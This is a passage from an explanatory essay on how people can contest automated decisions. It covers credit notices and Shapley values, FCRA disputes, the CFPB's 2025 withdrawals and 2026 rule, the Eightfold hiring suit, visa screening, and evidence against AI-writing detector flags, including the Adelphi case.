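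Machine-learning models add a further complication, because they do not give each factor its own points. The effect of a late payment may depend on how much the person owes. A common solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. Applied to a credit model, the method starts from a reference applicant and switches that applicant's factors to Elena's values one by one, noting how far the score drops at each step. Since the drop can depend on the order of the switches, the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

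Shapley value of a factor = average, over all orders, of (score before the switch − score after it)

On the scorecard the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the same as the shortfalls in the table. Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a three-factor model that gives the reference applicant a score of 220. Elena's late payments alone would lower that by 16 points, her card balances alone by 14 and her short credit history alone by 22. But the model takes off 20 more points when an applicant has both late payments and high balances. Elena's score is therefore 220 − 16 − 14 − 22 − 20 = 148, and she fails again.

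| Factor | Points lost if only this factor changes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 16 | 26 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 14 | 24 |
| Age of oldest account | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 52 | 72 |

The score loses the extra 20 points when the second of the two factors is switched. Late payments come second in half of the orders and card balances in the other half, so each factor is assigned 10 of those points. A lender that tests each factor separately would list the age of her oldest account and late payments, while one that uses Shapley values would list late payments and card balances. The Shapley list is arguably better, because testing factors separately leaves 20 of the 72 lost points unexplained. However, Shapley values also need a reference applicant, so the lender must still choose between the two comparison groups.

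The commentary allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples. Both examples assume that each factor has its own average score, which a model like this one does not produce. Lenders therefore have considerable freedom in choosing which reasons to list, even if each one is true.

### Why a correct notice can hide an error

Suppose the late payment on Elena's file belongs to another woman with the same name. Without it, she would have received the full 100 points for late payments instead of 45, bringing her total to exactly 200, so she was refused the loan because of the error. Yet if the lender compared her with people who barely passed and listed two reasons, her letter would mention only her short credit history and her card balances, both recorded correctly, and she would have no particular reason to look for a mistake.

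If the lender used the other method, her letter would give a reason like "delinquent credit obligations", which is more useful but would still leave out which account was overdue, when, and by how much. If Aisha, the mortgage applicant from the first section whose bank had the wrong debt ratio on file, were given the reason "excessive obligations in relation to income", it would accurately describe the bank's reasoning but give her no sign that the bank had misread her income.

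Elena needs the file, and the FCRA notice helps her get it by naming the agency that supplied the report and stating that she can have a free copy. The copy should list the account that is not hers. Aisha is worse off, because her bank may have made the mistake in its own records, which no agency holds. The right to see information from other sources is also weaker. If a lender refuses credit because of information from a company that is not a reporting agency, the U.S. Code lets the applicant ask in writing for "the nature of the information" but does not entitle them to a copy.

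The Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the purpose of the ECOA notice as making lending decisions transparent and protecting against discrimination. Congress did not design the notice mainly to catch clerical mistakes. A lender that has to write down a reason may hesitate to refuse someone for an illegal one.

### A dispute from letter to answer

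Elena now tells the agency in writing that the late payment is not hers and encloses a letter from her bank. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1681i. Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the agency has 30 days to investigate free of charge, or up to 45 if she sends relevant new information within those 30 days. It can end the investigation early if it reasonably finds the dispute frivolous, for example because she has given too little information. It then has five business days to tell her why and what information it needs.

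The agency must also notify the furnisher (the lender or other company that supplied the entry) within five business days of receiving the dispute, and include all relevant information that Elena sent. In practice, the big agencies do this through a shared electronic system, e-OSCAR. Staff or software turn her letter into a short code, such as the one for "not his or hers", sometimes with a line of text. The CFPB found in 2012 that the agencies passed about 85% of disputed items on to furnishers, generally without the documents people had mailed in. The agencies have since made it possible to attach them.

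The furnisher then checks its records and replies that the entry is correct, needs changing or should be deleted. If the lender entered the late payment under the wrong Elena, comparing the agency's entry with the lender's database will only confirm the mistake. Linda Johnson faced this problem when the card company MBNA held her responsible for her husband's credit card debt. She said she had only been allowed to use the card and had never agreed to pay for it. MBNA's staff checked that the name and address in the dispute matched the company's computer records, but did not look for the original application. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld a jury's award of $90,300 to her, holding that a furnisher must investigate a dispute reasonably, not just superficially.

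The procedure's best feature is that the agency must correct or delete an entry it cannot verify, as well as one that turns out to be wrong. Elena therefore wins her dispute if the furnisher does not answer. The Texas counties in the first section put the burden of proof on flagged voters instead, by writing to ask them to prove their citizenship.

Elena should receive the result and a revised copy of her report within five business days of the end of the investigation. If she asks how the agency checked the entry, it has 15 days to describe the procedure. If she loses, she can add a statement of her side to the file, which the agency may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. If she wins, she can have the agency notify anyone she names who received the wrong entry in the past six months, or in the past two years for employers. The agency can restore the entry only if the furnisher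 certifies that it is accurate, and must then tell her within five business days.

The law requires the agency to correct Elena's file, but it does not require the lender to reopen her application, so she has to apply again, perhaps at a higher interest rate. The dispute procedure covers only whether information is accurate and complete, so she also cannot use it to argue that the lender gives too much weight to late payments.

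### How often the files are wrong

The best measurement of errors in credit files is still a Federal Trade Commission study from 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 randomly chosen people go through their reports from the three national agencies and dispute whatever looked wrong. About 26% found at least one error that might have mattered. The agencies changed the reports of 21%, and 13% of all participants had a different credit score as a result. About 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan. If the same share held across the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files, that would be ten million people.

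About four in five people who filed a dispute got some change to their credit report. Ordinary applicants may do worse because they do not have researchers to help them find and describe errors. The figure is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because agencies delete entries they cannot verify, including some true ones, and keep some false ones when the furnisher's records contain the same mistake.

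In a follow-up published in 2015, the commission contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. Thirty-seven now accepted that the agency had been right, while 84 still believed their reports contained an error. Half of those 84 planned to drop their disputes. Some of these 42 people may have been mistaken, but a decision-maker that counts only active disputes would record them all as satisfied.

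Newer surveys report more errors. When Consumer Reports, a product-testing and advocacy organisation, had more than 4,300 volunteers check their credit reports in 2024, 44% found at least one error and 27% found one that could hurt their finances. But people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody verified the errors they reported, so the results do not show that credit files have become less accurate since 2012.

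Equifax, one of the three national credit reporting agencies, was handling about 765,000 disputes a month when the CFPB fined it $15 million in January 2025 over how it investigated them. According to the CFPB, Equifax had ignored documents that people sent in and let deleted errors reappear. Spending ten minutes on each dispute would take about 127,500 hours a month, or the full-time work of roughly 800 people.

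### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

As lenders began to use machine learning, some argued that they could not give specific reasons for refusing credit because nobody understood the models well enough. The CFPB rejected this argument in a 2022 circular, stating that lenders must give reasons however complex the algorithm is. A lender that cannot explain its model's refusals therefore should not use the model to refuse credit.

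The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives more detail on what counts as a specific reason. It says that lenders may not simply tick the closest match on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample form. If a model refuses a woman because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably won't do, even if the lender believes that her profession limits her income. If a lender cuts a man's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to mention the kind of shop or goods.

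Industry lawyers objected to the circular. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law-firm blog, pointed out that it demanded much more detail about unusual data than about traditional credit data, since the bureau's own form contains phrases as broad as "unable to verify income". The inconsistency is real, but people can guess what a late payment is and look for it in their credit report. They would probably not guess that a lender had counted their visits to pawn shops, and those visits would not appear in the report.

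The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025, under the Trump administration. On the same day, the bureau withdrew its 2022 circular on investigating disputes properly and its 2021 opinion on matching people by name alone, the practice that had hurt Sergio Ramirez. Holland & Knight (2025) reported that the bureau's stated policy was to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the bureau withdrew 67 documents and did not question the analysis in any of them.

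The withdrawal did not change the law. The circulars had interpreted the ECOA and Regulation B without creating new duties, and the commentary still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored. A lender that ticks the closest box on the form therefore takes the same legal risk as before. But borrowers have lost official examples they could show to a lender or a judge, and the regulator is presumably less willing to enforce the rules. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still bring cases.

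The CFPB next changed Regulation B itself, in a rule published on 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July. The rule ends disparate-impact liability under the regulation. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as giving points for time at the same address, harms one racial or other protected group much more than others without a good enough business reason. Under the new rule, a borrower has to show that the lender meant to discriminate. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists § 1002.9, which covers adverse-action notices, among the provisions left unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down.

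The rule still affects recourse, because disparate-impact claims could reveal patterns that notices cannot. If Elena's letter lists "time at current address", she can check whether the lender has the right date. She cannot tell whether that factor shuts out far more immigrants than other applicants, which would only show up in statistics on thousands of people. A successful claim could also help applicants who never complained. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and many states have their own laws. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an article by the law firm Venable, suggests that lenders outside housing may now experiment more with new data and machine learning. If so, more people will get letters with unfamiliar reasons, even though the official examples of how to write them are no longer in force.

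### Job applicants: the Eightfold suit

The FCRA has always covered some reports about job applicants, and it protects these applicants more strongly than people applying for credit. An employer needs the applicant's written permission to get a report and must give them a copy before acting on it, so the applicant has a chance to correct a mistake before losing the job. The vetting firm in the first section, which searches people's posts for a hospital, would probably count as a reporting agency. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission considered Social Intelligence, a company that searched applicants' social media for employers, to be one.

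A suit against Eightfold AI, whose hiring platform many large companies use, concerns whether the FCRA also covers software that ranks applicants. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed it in California on 20 January 2026, according to FindLaw. Eightfold scores candidates from zero to five on how well they fit a job, which nobody disputes, according to Fortune (2026). The plaintiffs allege that it also draws on social media profiles, location data and online activity, and that it labels people with terms like "team player" and "introvert" before anyone reads their applications, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). A human may never look at applications from candidates with low scores. The law firm Outten & Golden, which represents the plaintiffs with the nonprofit Towards Justice, says that applicants do not learn that a report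 exists, cannot see it and cannot dispute it.

Eightfold denies the allegations and says it does not scrape social media. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software which employers build into their own systems and use on information that applicants provided. On that view, Eightfold does not produce consumer reports, because the employer is analysing its own files. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the motion.

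Both sides have plausible arguments. The FCRA defines a consumer report broadly enough to include communications about someone's character or general reputation, and a label such as "introvert" seems to fit that. But the law is aimed at companies that assemble or evaluate information on people to supply it to others. If Eightfold only processes the CV that an applicant sent to one employer, it looks like a software supplier. If it adds data from elsewhere, or builds profiles that it reuses for other employers, it looks much more like TransUnion. The outcome may therefore depend on where the data come from, which the two sides dispute and applicants cannot find out for themselves. National Law Review raises another possible defence, an exemption for information that comes solely from a company's own dealings with the person.

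In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for hiring, which might have helped the plaintiffs, but the agency withdrew it along with other documents in May 2025. The suit has since moved to federal court. It was apparently still undecided on 1 October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) discussed what would follow if the court accepted the plaintiffs' theory.

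Even a complete victory would help applicants less than it might seem. An applicant whose profile named the wrong employer or left out a degree could dispute the error as Elena disputed the late payment. A score of two out of five would be harder to dispute because it is a prediction, and an investigator would have no record to check it against. The FCRA also lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, and Eightfold could argue that a match score is one. The ECOA requires reasons only for credit decisions, so a rejected job applicant might get a copy of the report without learning which part affected the decision.

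### Visa holders: when nobody sends a notice

The US State Department's screening of visa holders lacks the first element of the credit model. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department's "Catch and Revoke" programme was using AI to go through the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent support for Hamas or other groups that the US lists as terrorist organisations. In August 2025 the department said it was continuously reviewing all 55 million people who held valid US visas, though not necessarily their posts. Between President Trump's return to office and January 2026, it revoked more than 100,000 visas, about 8,000 of them student visas. Many of these revocations involved overstays or criminal charges, and the department has not said how many began with a flag from software.

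Immigration law allows the Secretary of State to revoke a visa at any time. Under State Department regulations, consular officers should notify the person if practicable, unless the department instructs them otherwise, but the revocation takes effect even if no notice arrives. Courts can review a revocation only as part of a deportation case in which the revocation is the sole ground for deportation. Applicants who are refused a visa usually have a right to written notice of the legal provision involved, but not when the refusal is on security grounds, which include support for terrorism.

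The US State Department revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, in March 2025, after she had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. According to an internal memo, the revocation was "silent" and the department would not inform her. She learned of it only after immigration agents had arrested her on the street. Her case shows that the department can act on a person's published words without telling them. There is no public evidence that AI picked her out, so the case does not show how accurate the software is.

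The government defends secrecy on the grounds that a warning could allow a dangerous person to flee or destroy evidence. That may justify a delay in some cases, but it is a weak reason for never giving notice, or for withholding a post that the person wrote and published herself. The FCRA's exception for the same concern is narrower. A federal agency that wants a report on someone for employment purposes can avoid the public-records rule in § 1681k on national security grounds, but only if its head makes a written finding.

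At the false-flag rate in the first section's example, software that read the posts of one million visa holders would wrongly flag about 5,000 people. One might be a student who had quoted a Hamas statement to condemn it. Without a notice, she might not learn that anything was wrong until an airline refused to let her board.

In October 2025, three unions sued over the screening of posts, arguing that it had led members to delete posts and stay off social media. Their case rests on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, not on any right to notice or correction. In a separate case the month before, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration's policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech was unconstitutional. University teachers' associations had brought that case on behalf of their members, so the judge could examine the policy without each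 member having to prove that software had flagged them.

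## What evidence shows that a judgment was wrong

A person who has received a notice and a reason still has to show that the judgment was wrong. An explanation of how the software works can help, but it is rarely grounds for reversal on its own. Freiesleben and colleagues asked what evidence should change a decision-maker's mind by the decision-maker's own standards. Most disputes never reach a court, so people usually have to persuade the organisation that judged them.

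### Levels of contestability

Suppose a university accuses a student, Nadia, of handing in an essay that a chatbot wrote, and that it punishes students whenever the probability of cheating is above 0.8. There are three decisions to distinguish:

- the normatively correct decision, which matches the truth: punish if y = 1
- the epistemically correct decision, which applies the university's threshold to accurate facts and the true probability: punish if p(x) > τ
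- the actual decision, which relies on the software's estimate and the stored data: punish if p̂(x̃) > τ

If 90 of every 100 essays with the same measured features as Nadia's are AI-written, punishing all 100 students is epistemically correct, although ten are innocent. If the software estimates 90 but the true figure is 60, punishing any of the students, even the 60 who cheated, is epistemically incorrect because the university's threshold requires stronger evidence.

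Nadia can contest the actual decision by showing that it differs from either of the other two. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern people similar to her.

| Level | What the person can show | Evidence that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision does not match the truth | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision does not follow from accurate facts and the true probability | Incorrect facts, predictive multiplicity |
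| Somewhere contestable | The software decides some very similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimate is off for some very similar case | LIME |

Only the top two levels justify a reversal. Nearly every model makes a mistake somewhere, so the bottom two say little about Nadia.

### Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors

The bottom half of the table lists the standard tools for explaining a model's decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues tried them on a well-known set of 1,000 German loan records.

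A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the result. For example, a model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted him if he had asked for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a loan easier to get, and the example shows that the model treats two almost identical applicants differently. It does not prove that the refusal was wrong. If both applicants deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions is a mistake, but that may be the hypothetical approval.

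LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to the applicant's details, records the model's estimate each time and fits a simple linear formula that gives each factor a weight. For the same applicant, the size of the loan had a positive weight, which again conflicts with common sense. If the formula fits closely enough, the model's estimates must be off for some similar people, but the decisions about them may still be right. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5, and its model's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as the true chance rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The bank still correctly lends to everyone in that range.

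Anchors searches for a short rule that is enough to determine a model's decision almost regardless of the other details. In the German data, one such rule was a loan term of more than 31 months combined with a certain current-account status. The model refused all 83 applicants in its training data who fitted this rule. A loan officer might believe that a good savings record should be enough for approval. If the officer is right, the model has misjudged any applicants who fit both rules, but this is not evidence that it misjudged those who fit only the model's rule.

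The intuitions can also be wrong. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may look almost identical on paper, but only the 18-year-old can legally sign for a loan. The first two examples also do not show how often a bank's real model behaves this way, because the model behind them was deliberately crude. It was right about 68% of applicants, while approving everyone would have been right for roughly 70%.

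### What counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about counterfactuals in cases of discrimination. If an employer's software rejected Kenji but would have accepted him had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has a strong basis for a complaint. The dependence on race is itself the wrong, so nobody has to establish whether Kenji would have been good at the job. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set discrimination aside.

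It is hard to get the right counterfactual. Changing only an applicant's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her an interview. With two such characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. An employer that picks which counterfactual to disclose can instead tell a rejected applicant that another internship would have helped, which may be equally true.

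Counterfactuals are less useful when a model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the link between veganism and fatigue is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. He can rebut the prediction only if he knows why the model's prediction depends on veganism and how thalassemia affects iron levels, and many patients would not know this.

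When the data contain an error, such as the wrong debt ratio in Aisha's mortgage file, a counterfactual helps only if it happens to involve the incorrect entry. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could simply ask applicants to confirm their records.

To make counterfactuals more useful, Huang and Grote propose "multi-shot" queries, in which the person tests her own hypotheses on the model. Her queries would be limited, because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's private information. A case worker who knows the system would help her choose, since people often don't realise which facts about themselves are relevant. Huang and Grote leave open whether she should try the most likely explanations first or spread her queries across different kinds of error.

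### Predictive multiplicity

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as which random numbers to start with. The same data and methods can therefore produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and Freiesleben and colleagues want decision-makers to tell each person how much of it there was in their case.

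Suppose 100 equally good models assess Nadia's essay, and 62 flag it while 38 do not. Given the essay's features, one of the two answers is epistemically correct, though nobody knows which. If it is "flag", 38 models are wrong, and if it is "do not flag", 62 are. In either case at least 38% are wrong:

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(0.62, 0.38) = 0.38

This bound assumes that the facts about Nadia are correct, that the 100 models were drawn at random from the same development process without regard to her data, and that the university has no good reason to think the model it used is better than the rest. Because 100 models are only a sample, the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower.

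The 38% is a lower bound on the chance that a model picked at random is wrong about Nadia. It is not the probability that she is innocent or that the flag she received is wrong. The 62 models that flagged her gave the same answer, so they are either all right or all wrong, and counting them does not show which. If all 100 models had flagged her, the bound would be zero, but they could still all be wrong because they learned the same mistake from the same data.

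Freiesleben and colleagues treat multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, which seems too strong for a 62–38 split. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the result, and this split fits the first description much better. It gives the university a strong reason to have someone read the essay, but only a weak one to declare Nadia innocent. If nobody will read it, the university will struggle to defend punishing her for a result that may depend on a supplier's random numbers.

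### Incorrect facts and what-if queries

Elena, the loan applicant from the previous section whose file contained another woman's late payment, has a simpler argument. Once she proves the late payment wasn't hers, the lender can rerun its model on the corrected data. When it does, she passes, so the lender can keep refusing her only if it doubts its own model. If her score had still been too low, the error would not have caused the refusal.

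To find out whether the error mattered, Elena needs what-if access, meaning that she can submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's estimate for each. This is nearly the same as a multi-shot query, except that Huang and Grote's applicants are still looking for the error, while Elena has already found it. Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to this kind of evidence. Their argument is strongest for the stored data, which the CJEU has confirmed people may check, and weakest for the predictions of models that the company never used.

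Software that judges writing can receive incorrect inputs too. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran AI-writing detectors on the essays of nearly 7,500 applicants to an American master's programme. The text they extracted from the files included essay questions, student details and stray formatting. When they removed this material, the verdict changed for 1,015 essays, 865 of which went from AI-written to not AI-written. A student in Nadia's position should therefore ask what text the detector scanned.

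### Overruling evidence

The university's data may be accurate, its model may be right about essays like Nadia's, and she may still be innocent. She then needs facts that the model never considered, such as handwritten notes, successive drafts or a version history that shows the essay growing over several evenings. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. If e stands for the new facts, they overrule the flag when

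p(x) > τ but p(x, e) ≤ τ

The argument for admitting such evidence is based on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues also offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the models are ideal. The proof works for a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8 the expected number of wrong decisions can rise. For example, new evidence might lower some students' probability of having cheated from 0.81 to 0.79, and the university would then clear them even though most of them had cheated. The expected harm still cannot rise if the university considers one false flag as bad as four missed cheats, which is the trade-off that a threshold of 0.8 implies.

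No model takes Nadia's notebook as an input, so a person has to judge how much it changes the probability. The size of the change depends partly on how reliable the detector was.

### How reliable AI-writing detectors are

It can be hard to tell what a detector's score means, let alone whether it is right. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing.

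Application essays from before ChatGPT are a good test of AI detectors because people almost certainly wrote them. Isley and colleagues found that the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram, on their strictest settings, wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% and 0.3% of these applicants, respectively. The detectors also have a "mixed" category for text that they attribute partly to AI. Counting "mixed" as a flag raised Pangram's figure for 2022 from 0.5% to 11.9%, so which results a university treats as an accusation can matter more than which detector it uses.

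*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested the same two products on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 1% for that kind of text. GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose language model, flagged 46.7% of them, so a lecturer who asks a chatbot whether a student cheated may get a much worse answer than from a specialised detector. On abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Nobody knows how many of those flags were false, since some of the researchers had probably used AI to write their abstracts.

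The detectors performed worse on text with mixed authorship. When a language model polished existing abstracts, they flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. When the team ran AI-written versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. A student who openly uses AI to improve her English may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises an essay written entirely by a chatbot. However, the test used published abstracts rather than student essays, and the polishing went beyond correcting grammar. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also warns that detectors perform poorly on jointly written essays and on short ones.

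To see how strongly a version history supports a student's claim of innocence, suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, 2,000 of them written by AI. A detector correctly flags 1,600 of these and wrongly flags 80 of the other 8,000, or 1%, so about 95% of its flags are right. Suppose also that 80% of the innocent students can produce a convincing version history, and that 2% of the guilty ones can fake one.

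| Flagged students | Innocent | Guilty | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 1,600 | 95% |
| With a convincing history | 64 | 32 | 33% |
| Without one | 16 | 1,568 | 99% |

A convincing history lowers the probability of guilt from 95% to 33%, which is well below the university's threshold, so the university should drop those cases. But this result depends heavily on how hard a history is to fake. If 20% of the guilty students could fake one, for instance by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay, 83% of the students with a convincing history would be guilty.

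### The Adelphi case

Orion Newby was an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York when his professor gave one of his history essays a zero in November 2024. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism and AI checker, had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI. According to The College Fix, his family cited as evidence his handwritten notes and hours of work with tutors, which they said had produced the polished style that Turnitin flagged. He also sent the university results from two other detectors, which had both classified the essay as human-written.

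The university rejected his appeal, and he sued. He used New York's Article 78 proceeding, in which a court examines whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, as the law firm LCW explains in *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026). In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from his record. She relied partly on an email to Newby in which the professor said he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. She also found that the university had ignored the other detectors' results, denied Newby an adviser and let the same official handle both the original finding and the appeal.

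Marber did not decide who wrote Orion Newby's essay, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not use AI. Her judgment does not mention notes or drafts. The results from the other detectors were not strong evidence, because an accused student can try several detectors and submit only the favourable results. Newby won mainly because the university had handled his case badly. If it had followed its own procedure and still disbelieved him, the court would have had much less reason to intervene.

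Students sometimes succeed without a lawsuit. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F received after a similar accusation.

### Disputes about words

Whether a chatbot wrote an essay is a question of fact. The three kinds of evidence are less useful for the many automated assessments of writing that concern what the words mean.

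Few organisations could train 100 large language models to measure multiplicity (how often equally accurate models disagree), but most could easily run one model ten times or reword its instructions. If a forum's model flags a member's post in six runs out of ten, she can fairly object that her ban depended on luck. But the four runs that did not flag the post do not establish a 40% chance of error, because all ten used the same trained model. The forum could also remove the disagreement between runs by setting the model to choose its most likely answer every time.

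Repeated runs or different models may agree only because they share a bias. Schnell recounts a test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were wrongly flagged by at least one. Those detectors are now several years old, and Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants. But any set of models that learned from similar text could still make the same mistake.

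What-if queries can show whether missing context mattered. The woman in the first section who posted a threat she had received could resubmit the post along with the message she was answering. Changing the wording of a text gives weaker evidence. When Liang's team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the 91 essays, the average false-positive rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%. An innocent student who tried this would find that the detector rated her essay as more human after AI had helped with it. That is a good reason to distrust the detector, but like the loan applicant who should have asked for more money, she would have shown only that it makes mistakes on texts similar to hers.

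Some disputes would remain even if everyone had all the facts. Suppose a man writes that somebody should burn down his landlord's office, and a platform bans him for making a threat. The platform has the right man and the right post, and every model it tries classifies the post as a threat. He says he was joking. Earlier messages showing that he and his friends often talk this way could count as overruling evidence. But if careful readers still disagree about whether the post was a threat, there is no agreed correct answer for the evidence to establish.

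Rules cause the same problem. Newby's professor accused him of using Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects grammar and can also generate text. Whether this is cheating depends on which functions the student used and what the university allows. If a university permits AI for improving language, many of the flags on Karr and colleagues' polished abstracts would be false. The same flags would be correct under the rules of the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, which banned generative AI. A student in such a dispute needs the text of the rule and, ideally, examples of how the university has applied it to others. Her drafts might even count against her by showing where she used the program.

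### Gaming, cost and the burden of proof

Decision-makers may object that letting people query the software would teach them how to fool it. This is a serious concern in lending, where applicants can change what they report about themselves. It is less serious when the software judges what someone has already written, since nobody can change that, though a spammer could use the answers to write the next post. Secrecy does little to protect AI-writing detectors, since anyone can already use a humanizer to evade them. Allowing only people the software has flagged to make a few queries, and only about their own case, would limit most of the remaining risk.

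The amount of work needed to gather this evidence varies widely. Measuring multiplicity takes a lot of work because the decision-maker has to train and check many models it will never use, whereas reading a student's drafts may take half an hour. Review by case workers falls somewhere in between. In the first section's example, spending an hour on each of the 59,450 flagged people would occupy about 33 full-time staff for a year. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decision-maker lacks the resources to help people contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them. This argument is persuasive for loans and expulsions but less so for hiding a comment under a video.

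Both accounts leave the accused person to find the error and produce the evidence. How fair that is depends on the precision of the flags. When only 16% are right, as in the first section's example, most of the people asked to prove their innocence are innocent, so the decision-maker should read the cases before accusing anyone. When 95% are right, it is more reasonable to ask for an explanation, but the request still harms innocent people who have no evidence to show. In the table above, 16 innocent students could not produce a version history, and the university would now be 99% sure that each had cheated. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities pair every flag with the student's drafting history. A university that intends to do this should tell students at the start of term to write in software that saves one.

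## Designing models to show evidence that can be challenged

Nadia, the student accused of handing in a chatbot's essay, has to gather her own evidence because the university has little more than a score to show her. A decision-maker could take over part of that work by having its software store a record with every flag, setting out the rule, passages, facts and inferences behind it in a form the person can check. This is feasible for judgments about what people wrote, because the writing is on file. It is harder to ensure that the record describes what produced the flag.

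### A record for one post from 2019

Suppose Owen applies in 2026 to coach a children's football team. The club pays a screening firm, whose software goes through his old posts and flags one from 2019 as a threat. A useful record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for Owen's post |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Has publicly threatened a person with violence", version 3, in force since January 2025, covers posts from the past ten years |
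| Passage | "Dave, if you block my drive one more time I'll kill you", neighbourhood group, 9 June 2019, 18:42, link to the stored copy |
| Context | Dave's post an hour earlier about parking for a barbecue; the archive holds no replies to Owen |
| Authorship | The account has Owen's name, town and email address; the firm has not checked whether anyone else used it |
| Inference | Owen addresses a real person and writes that he will kill him; people who write this usually mean to frighten; so the post is a threat |
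| Evidence on the other side | The software looked for signs of a joke, a quotation or an apology, and found only that the phrase is a common exaggeration |
| Software | Model name and version, instructions, settings, date of the run |
| What would change the result | A friendly reply from Dave (with an invented one added, nine of ten reruns produced no flag) |

Owen can now check for each of the errors described in the first section. If another Owen wrote the post, the mistake is in the authorship entry. A wrong date or a garbled quotation would show up in the passage, and a misreading would show up in the context or the inference. He could also see whether the rule covered posts from 2019.

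From the record, Owen can also see what context the firm is missing. Dave is his brother, and Owen remembers him replying, "You'll have to catch me first." A screenshot of that reply could get the flag overruled. Without the record, Owen might have used his one letter to the club to list people who would vouch for his character.

Splitting the inference into steps lets Owen challenge the weakest one. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished an argument's grounds, the facts it starts with, from its warrant, the general rule that leads from those facts to the conclusion. Backing is whatever supports the warrant. *GroundWork* (2026) uses this scheme to turn collections of documents into graphs of arguments that an analyst can revise. Owen accepts the grounds, since he did write the post. He disputes the warrant that people who write such things usually mean to frighten. The firm would need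 backing for that warrant, such as a sample of similar posts that people had read in full.

The software entry lets the firm repeat the assessment. Nobody can rerun a model after its supplier retires it, so the firm should run its tests on the day of the flag and store the results.

### Checking the record before anyone relies on it

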